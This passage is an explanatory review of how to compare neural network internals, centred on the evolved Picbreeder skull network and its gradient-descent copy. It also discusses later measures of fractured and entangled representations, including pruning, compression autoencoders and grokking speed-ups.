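| Can a person understand the units one at a time? | Reordering of units | Sparsity, modularity, matching distance |

Almost every comparison between separately trained networks should ignore the order of the units, which is arbitrary. Whether to ignore rotation as well depends on the layer. There is a strong case for keeping the native axes just after a ReLU, and in vision networks, where the native axes of separately trained models align. The case is weaker in the residual stream of a language model, where the native axes have a consistent but small advantage.

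Researchers can test whether the units' axes are special by rotating the activations at random several times and recomputing the score. If the original score lies within the range of the rotated ones, the measure gives no evidence that the axes are special. Shah and Khosla's method for comparing networks has two forms, one that matches units as they are and one that also searches for the best rotation. If the second form gives a much better match on held-out data, the two networks share a geometry that matching individual units misses.

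When the inputs are symmetric, even a rotation-invariant comparison can exaggerate the difference between two codes. For the ring of four units, a researcher could correct for this by trying every shift of φ and keeping the closest match. This is possible only when the symmetry is known. In a network trained on photographs or text, researchers would first have to discover which changes to the inputs leave the task the same.

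## Two networks with the same output and different internals

Unlike the four artificial encodings, the two skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared are real. One evolved on a website where people bred pictures. The other was trained to produce the same picture by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce an error. Both are small enough for a person to inspect every unit, so they are a good test of what the measures can detect.

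### Networks that draw one picture

Each network maps a pixel's position to its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), the distance from the centre multiplied by 1.4, and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the picture. The units use several activation functions, including sines, which produce repeating stripes, and Gaussians, which have the same value at z and −z. A Gaussian unit that receives only x therefore produces a pattern with left-right symmetry.

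For a 256 by 256 pixel picture, a layer's activation matrix has 65,536 rows, one per pixel, so a researcher can draw each unit's column as a picture. This unit map shows the unit's response to every input in the data, which would be impossible for a unit in a language model.

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and let them choose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then randomly changed the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes added units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. Nobody set a target, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

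The evolved network has connections that skip layers in irregular ways. Kumar and colleagues therefore rebuilt it as an ordinary layered network, adding units that pass values along unchanged. This does not alter what the network computes. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The result looked identical to the original skull. (When they tried to train the evolved wiring without rebuilding it, all three attempts got stuck.)

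### Fractured and entangled

The unit maps of the two networks look very different. The evolved network has only 24 distinct maps, and its other units repeat them. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The copy's maps are made up of fine, irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in its output, not in any of its 12 hidden layers.

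Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces. For example, it computes the left and right halves of the skull separately. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent parts from affecting one another. By these definitions, the split encoding is mildly fractured because it uses different units for a dot on the left and a dot on the right, but it is not entangled because no unit mixes the two factors.

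The researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, another made an eye wink, and most changes preserved the skull's symmetry. Changing any weight in the copy produced meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast in a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the copy, weights that resized the apple also changed the stem. Copies that used only ReLU units were disordered too. The researchers chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but they also released the full set.

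Changing a weight preserves the picture's symmetry in one network but not in the other. Changing the weight from unit j to unit i by δ adds δ times unit j's map to the input of unit i. If all the maps from unit j's layer onwards are symmetric, every later unit still adds up symmetric maps, so the new picture is symmetric however large δ is. In the copy, the maps are asymmetric and their asymmetries cancel out only at the end, so changing one weight upsets the cancellation.

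This test favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder makes new pictures by changing weights. A lineage can continue only if some of those changes give pictures that people like, so the process selects for networks that respond well to weight changes. Gradient descent trained the copy only to match the colours. The sweeps show that two training histories can produce very different networks that output the same picture, but they do not show that the copy would do worse at a task neither network was selected for.

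The evolutionary algorithm seems less important than the lack of a target. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals.

### Is the copy only seen along the wrong axes?

One objection is that the copy might be as orderly as the original, but along different axes. If its layers were rotated versions of orderly ones, like the rotated encoding, its unit maps would look messy only because they are drawn in the native basis.

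Kumar and colleagues give two replies in an appendix. First, they replaced the units of each layer with its principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and drew a map for each component. These maps looked slightly more organised than the copy's unit maps but much less organised than those of the evolved skull. They acknowledge that this tests only one of infinitely many possible rotations.

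Their second reply does not depend on choosing the right rotation. They picked a random layer and changed a whole column of its weights along a random direction, which is the same as changing one weight in a randomly rotated network. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetrical variations, while the copy produced distortions. However, if the copy were orderly along one particular set of axes, a random direction would mix those axes and might also produce distortions. The evolved network's success shows that a well-organised network can pass the test, but not that all of them would.

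A stronger reply uses the fact that any weighted sum of symmetric maps is symmetric. If a rotation made every unit in a layer symmetric, rotating back would give weighted sums of symmetric maps, so the original units would have been symmetric too. The copy's asymmetric maps therefore cannot come from rotating a fully symmetric layer. But a rotation could separate a mixed layer into symmetric and asymmetric units, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

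A researcher could measure this directly. Let X be the centred activation matrix of a layer, and let M swap the row of each pixel with the row of its mirror image. The symmetric share of the layer's variance is

S = |X + MX|² / (4|X|²)

S is 1 if every map is symmetric, 0 if every map changes sign from left to right, as x does, and 1/2 if the two halves are unrelated. Rotating the units does not change S. S would probably distinguish the two skull networks, but to use it we must know in advance which regularity to look for.

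### Which existing measures could separate the pair

A measure that uses only a network's inputs and outputs cannot separate the two skulls, because their outputs nearly match. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose such a measure, the effective degree. They follow a straight line from one input to another and fit the network's output along it with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one member Tₖ of each degree k. If cₖ is the coefficient of Tₖ, then

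effective degree = Σ k|cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of inputs. An output that rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line scores 0.5, and one that rises from 0 to 1 along the parabola t² scores 0.75. In tests on ResNet-18 with 27 combinations of training settings, the effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy more closely than measures based on the weights did.

The two skull networks would have almost the same effective degree along any line across the picture, provided the distance from the centre is recalculated at each point. Averaging the full input lists of two pixels instead would usually give a distance too large for the new position, and training never made the networks' outputs match on such impossible inputs.

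Intrinsic dimension can't distinguish the networks either, at least in its exact form. The scaled distance from the centre changes at most 1.4 times as fast as the position, and all the activation functions have bounded slopes, so every layer is a Lipschitz function of x and y. Such functions cannot raise intrinsic dimension, so it is at most 2 in every layer of both networks. It can fall below 2 only in regions where all of a layer's unit maps have the same contour lines.

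Nearest-neighbour estimates are sensitive to folding and stretching, so they might differ between the networks. But the pixels would make a poor sample because they form a regular grid. A typical pixel's two nearest neighbours lie on opposite sides of it at almost equal distances, so TwoNN would divide by a number close to zero and greatly overestimate the dimension. Sampling random positions within the picture would avoid this problem.

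Measures that ignore rotation, such as the participation ratio, are good candidates for distinguishing the two networks, because the networks are not known to be rotations of each other. For 20 units with equal variance, the participation ratio is 4 if they consist of five copies each of four uncorrelated maps, and 20 if all their maps are uncorrelated. The evolved network repeats many of its maps and the copy appears not to, so the copy may well have a higher ratio. This would show that the copy repeats its maps less, but not whether the maps correspond to eyes and mouths.

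The standard sparsity formulas suit these networks badly. The networks' Gaussian units compute 2e^(−z²) − 1, which is close to −1 for any large input. A unit that picks out a thin band of the picture therefore has an activation near −1 almost everywhere else, and it would count as dense under a formula that uses absolute values.

A more basic problem with disentanglement scores is that the interesting factors never vary. Mouth height, for example, is the same in every row of the activation matrix because all the rows belong to one skull. A researcher could use x and y as the factors instead, but the score would then measure how the network stores position. The weight sweeps vary the mouth by changing the network, which no measure computed from a fixed activation matrix can do.

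A short description is not quite the same as a unified factored representation. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no simple way to make the skull wink or widen its jaw. The evolved network might therefore score better on description length because it reuses maps, but that score would not measure the property that makes its weights useful.

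Kumar and colleagues support their comparison with pictures. They do not report a linear dimension, intrinsic dimension, sparsity or disentanglement score for either skull network. Later researchers have tried to quantify the difference with new measures.

### Counting the weights that leave a skull a skull

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turn the weight sweep into a score. They add 0.5 to one non-zero weight at a time, redraw the picture, and ask a vision-language model whether it is still recognisable as the same object. The score is the share of non-zero weights for which the answer is yes.

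They used the score to test whether removing connections from a trained network makes it more orderly. Their method, similarity-based pruning, compares the unit maps within each layer and removes one unit from each pair whose maps are too similar. It then trains the remaining network further and repeats. For the skull, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
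|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based pruning, worst to best optimiser | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Evolved originals | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The highest scores appear to belong to the original Picbreeder networks, and the table is based on that assumption. If so, similarity-based pruning closes less than a third of the gap for the skull and the butterfly. The standard methods scored zero with similar numbers of weights, so counting non-zero weights would miss most of the difference between these networks.

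But it is unclear what the score measures, because the paper gives a "yes" from the vision-language model two nearly opposite meanings. In the main text, "yes" means that the picture still shows the same object, but in the prompt printed in the appendix, it means that the picture has changed in a meaningful way. A weight that has no effect counts in the network's favour under the first definition, as does a weight that turns the skull into something else under the second. Neither definition singles out visible changes that keep the skull intact, which were what made the evolved network impressive.

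The fixed step of 0.5 can also produce different scores for two networks that compute the same thing in essentially the same way. Some units pass their input on unchanged, so doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the picture the same. After this rescaling, a step of 0.5 has half its former effect when applied to an incoming weight and twice its former effect when applied to an outgoing one. Choosing the step in proportion to the effect of each weight would remove this difference.

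Do and colleagues also found that the result depended strongly on depth. The pruned skull network was most orderly with 12 layers, and the order disappeared with 11 or 13. The best depth varied by picture and tended to be greater for pictures that compress poorly as image files. But their rule for predicting the best depth was accurate only to within about six layers, a wide margin if an error of one layer can ruin the result.

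Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They estimate what share of the networks that fit a target are compositional, meaning that the networks build the target from separate reusable parts. They say that this share approaches 1 at the ideal width and depth, which would leave almost no other solutions for gradient descent to find. For a target with three parts, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 0.56 at that width and depth, but its table lists 0.0026 because the table divides by an extra power of the width. Neither number supports the claim that almost all solutions are compositional.

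### Making unit maps easier to compress

Another approach is to measure how regular the unit maps are. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) mentions an undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation to the activations of picture-drawing networks. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Along a row of 256 pixels, a smooth rise from −1 to 1 has a total variation of 2, while a pattern that switches between −1 and 1 at every pixel has 510. This measure would detect the copy's fine irregular patterns, but it would also penalise regular stripes and miss the irregularity of a smooth map with no symmetry.

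Sheppard and colleagues use compressibility instead. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to squeeze the activations of the main network through a narrow layer and rebuild them. The main network then learns to reduce

task error + λ × rebuilding error

so it has to draw the picture with activations that the autoencoder can rebuild. They call the autoencoder a unified factored organiser, or UFO. It learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the most irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network would weaken.

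One version of the method compresses the columns of an activation matrix, each of which is a complete unit map. The other compresses the rows, each of which is a layer's response to one pixel. In tests on the Picbreeder butterfly, the column version compressed each map to two numbers, and the row version compressed each row to four.

Both versions produced more regular and symmetrical maps than ordinary training. In the column version, many units had nearly the same map, while in the row version, many units had maps that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. This shows that gradient descent can reach more orderly networks without an evolutionary history. But the evidence consists of pictures of successful runs, and the researchers say that results varied with the random start. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

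In the row version, two numbers for the pixel coordinates and one for the layer could in principle identify any row, however disordered the network is. The autoencoder has four numbers available, but it fails on disordered activations because it is too small to learn a complicated rule for rebuilding them. Its error therefore reflects the complexity of that rule more than the intrinsic dimension of the activations.

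The column version has a different limitation, which is that an autoencoder with fully connected layers has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of every unit map in the same way would leave the maps just as easy to compress, although nobody could see a butterfly in them. The method therefore rewards maps for resembling one another, not for being smooth or symmetrical. This may be why it produced so many near-duplicates.

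### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues looked for a practical benefit in a test of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts solving new examples late in training. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97 and recorded when it first answered 99 percent of the other half correctly. They applied the autoencoder either to the units' activations or to the attention weights, which determine how much one position in the text draws on another. They also trained all these networks with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

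| Activity compressed | Steps with a trained autoencoder | Steps with a random, fixed autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, by column | 8,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| Attention weights, by row | 13,000 | 33,000 |
| Unit activations, by row | 31,000 | 41,000 |
| Unit activations, by column | 48,000 | 92,000 |
| None (weight decay only) | 98,000 | – |

The numbers are medians over eight runs. The fastest version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it needed 11,000 steps instead of 1.255 million, which is 114 times faster, but only six of the eight runs succeeded. Compressing attention weights by row was 78 times faster, and all eight runs succeeded.

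The random autoencoder is an important control because it has learned nothing about the network's regularities. It still reduced the steps for unit activations compressed by row from 98,000 to 41,000, and training it only reduced them a little further, to 31,000. Most of the gain may come from forcing activity through any narrow layer. Learned compression made a much larger difference for attention weights, but in the butterfly it is the unit activations that look disordered.

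The speed-ups are also measured in training steps, not total computation, and each step takes more computation because the autoencoder must also be run and trained. The column version would be hard to use on a large model because it needs a fixed place for every possible input. Even so, the grokking experiments, unlike the butterfly experiments, have an outcome that does not depend on whether a map looks orderly to a person.

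### Controls and a larger sample

*The Tangled Web They Weave* illustrates that order in a network does not necessarily come from learning. It measures how groups of units depend on one another in small networks that classify points by quadrant. The method changes an input so that a chosen group of units gradually becomes less active, then tests whether another unit's activation also changes. Groups linked in this way form a simplicial complex, which extends a network diagram from pairs to larger groups.

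Two hand-built networks gave complexes with at most 23 parts, each linking no more than three units. Trained networks of the same shapes gave complexes with up to 365 parts and links among as many as five units. Untrained networks with random weights gave complexes of similar size to the trained ones, so the size of a complex cannot show that a network has learned anything. For one of the two designs, five of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant.

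The same control would be useful for the skulls. A Gaussian unit connected only to x produces a symmetric map whatever its weight, so some of the evolved network's order may come from its wiring and activation functions. One experiment by Do and colleagues suggests this. They kept the evolved wiring and its fixed weights of 0 and 1, gave the other weights new random values, and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of the resulting unit maps were symmetrical, though less orderly than the originals. Measuring the maps before training would show how much of that symmetry was already there.

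Three hand-picked pictures are also a small sample. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Huizinga and colleagues in which weights with meaningful effects were common in Picbreeder networks, so the skull is probably not an exception. But all the networks on the site came from the same process of human selection, so evolved networks from another source would help.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaces Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models. Each run of the main experiments had 2,000 breeding sessions and published one picture per session. On a measure of how much the pictures varied in appearance, the human archive scored 0.68, while the standard set-up and purely random choices both scored 0.61. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.67, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures were then uninterpretable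 patterns.

Earle and colleagues evaluated the pictures and their family trees, and did not set out to reproduce the quality of the original networks' representations. Weight sweeps on the new networks could test whether breeding without a target tends to produce orderly internals, or whether human taste is also needed. Networks bred by random choice would be especially informative, since they are bred with the same algorithm and activation functions but almost no selection.

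### From one picture to a large model

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be as fractured and entangled as the skull copy, and that this could limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning. In their analogy, the skull picture stands for a model's entire behaviour, because it shows the network's output for every input.

The analogy leaves out an important difference in the data. The copy was trained on one skull, whose mouth never moved, so nothing in its training data indicated that the mouth was a separate part. The evolved network descended from networks that produced different faces, and people chose among the variations. A language model is also trained on many variations. Nouns, numbers and styles appear in countless combinations, which makes it useful to represent them separately. Shai and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent, and the transformers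 still represented independent processes in nearly separate subspaces.

The copy's hidden layers did not use the skull's symmetry, even though each half of the image nearly repeats the other. Reusing features across the halves would not have reduced the copy's error, because it trained on every pixel and had enough weights to fit each half separately. A language model, by contrast, has to predict text outside its training data, and a shared rule can help it do so.

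Most of the evidence from large models is behavioural. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. They conclude that it used different procedures for different objects. However, a single procedure could make the same mistakes if it received less reliable input about animals, and GPT-4 no longer made them. Behavioural tests cannot settle the question because, as the skull pair shows, either kind of internals can produce correct outputs.

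Sheppard and colleagues find signs of both unified and fractured representations in newer models. The orderly curves that researchers have found for weekdays, colours and counting suggest unified representations of those topics. As a sign of fracture, they cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes to the prompt that did not alter its meaning. They suggest that models represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and rare ones in a fractured way. This is plausible, but testing it would require a measure of fracture that works inside a large model, and they say better measures are still needed.

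Researchers could test the analogy at a manageable size by training one network on more pictures. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no orderly structure even after similarity-based pruning. But those three pictures have few parts in common, so reusing parts would have helped little. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight and so on. Researchers could then see whether the unit maps become more orderly as the number of skulls grows. If the skulls' mouths and eyes varied independently, researchers would also have the factors that disentanglement scores require.
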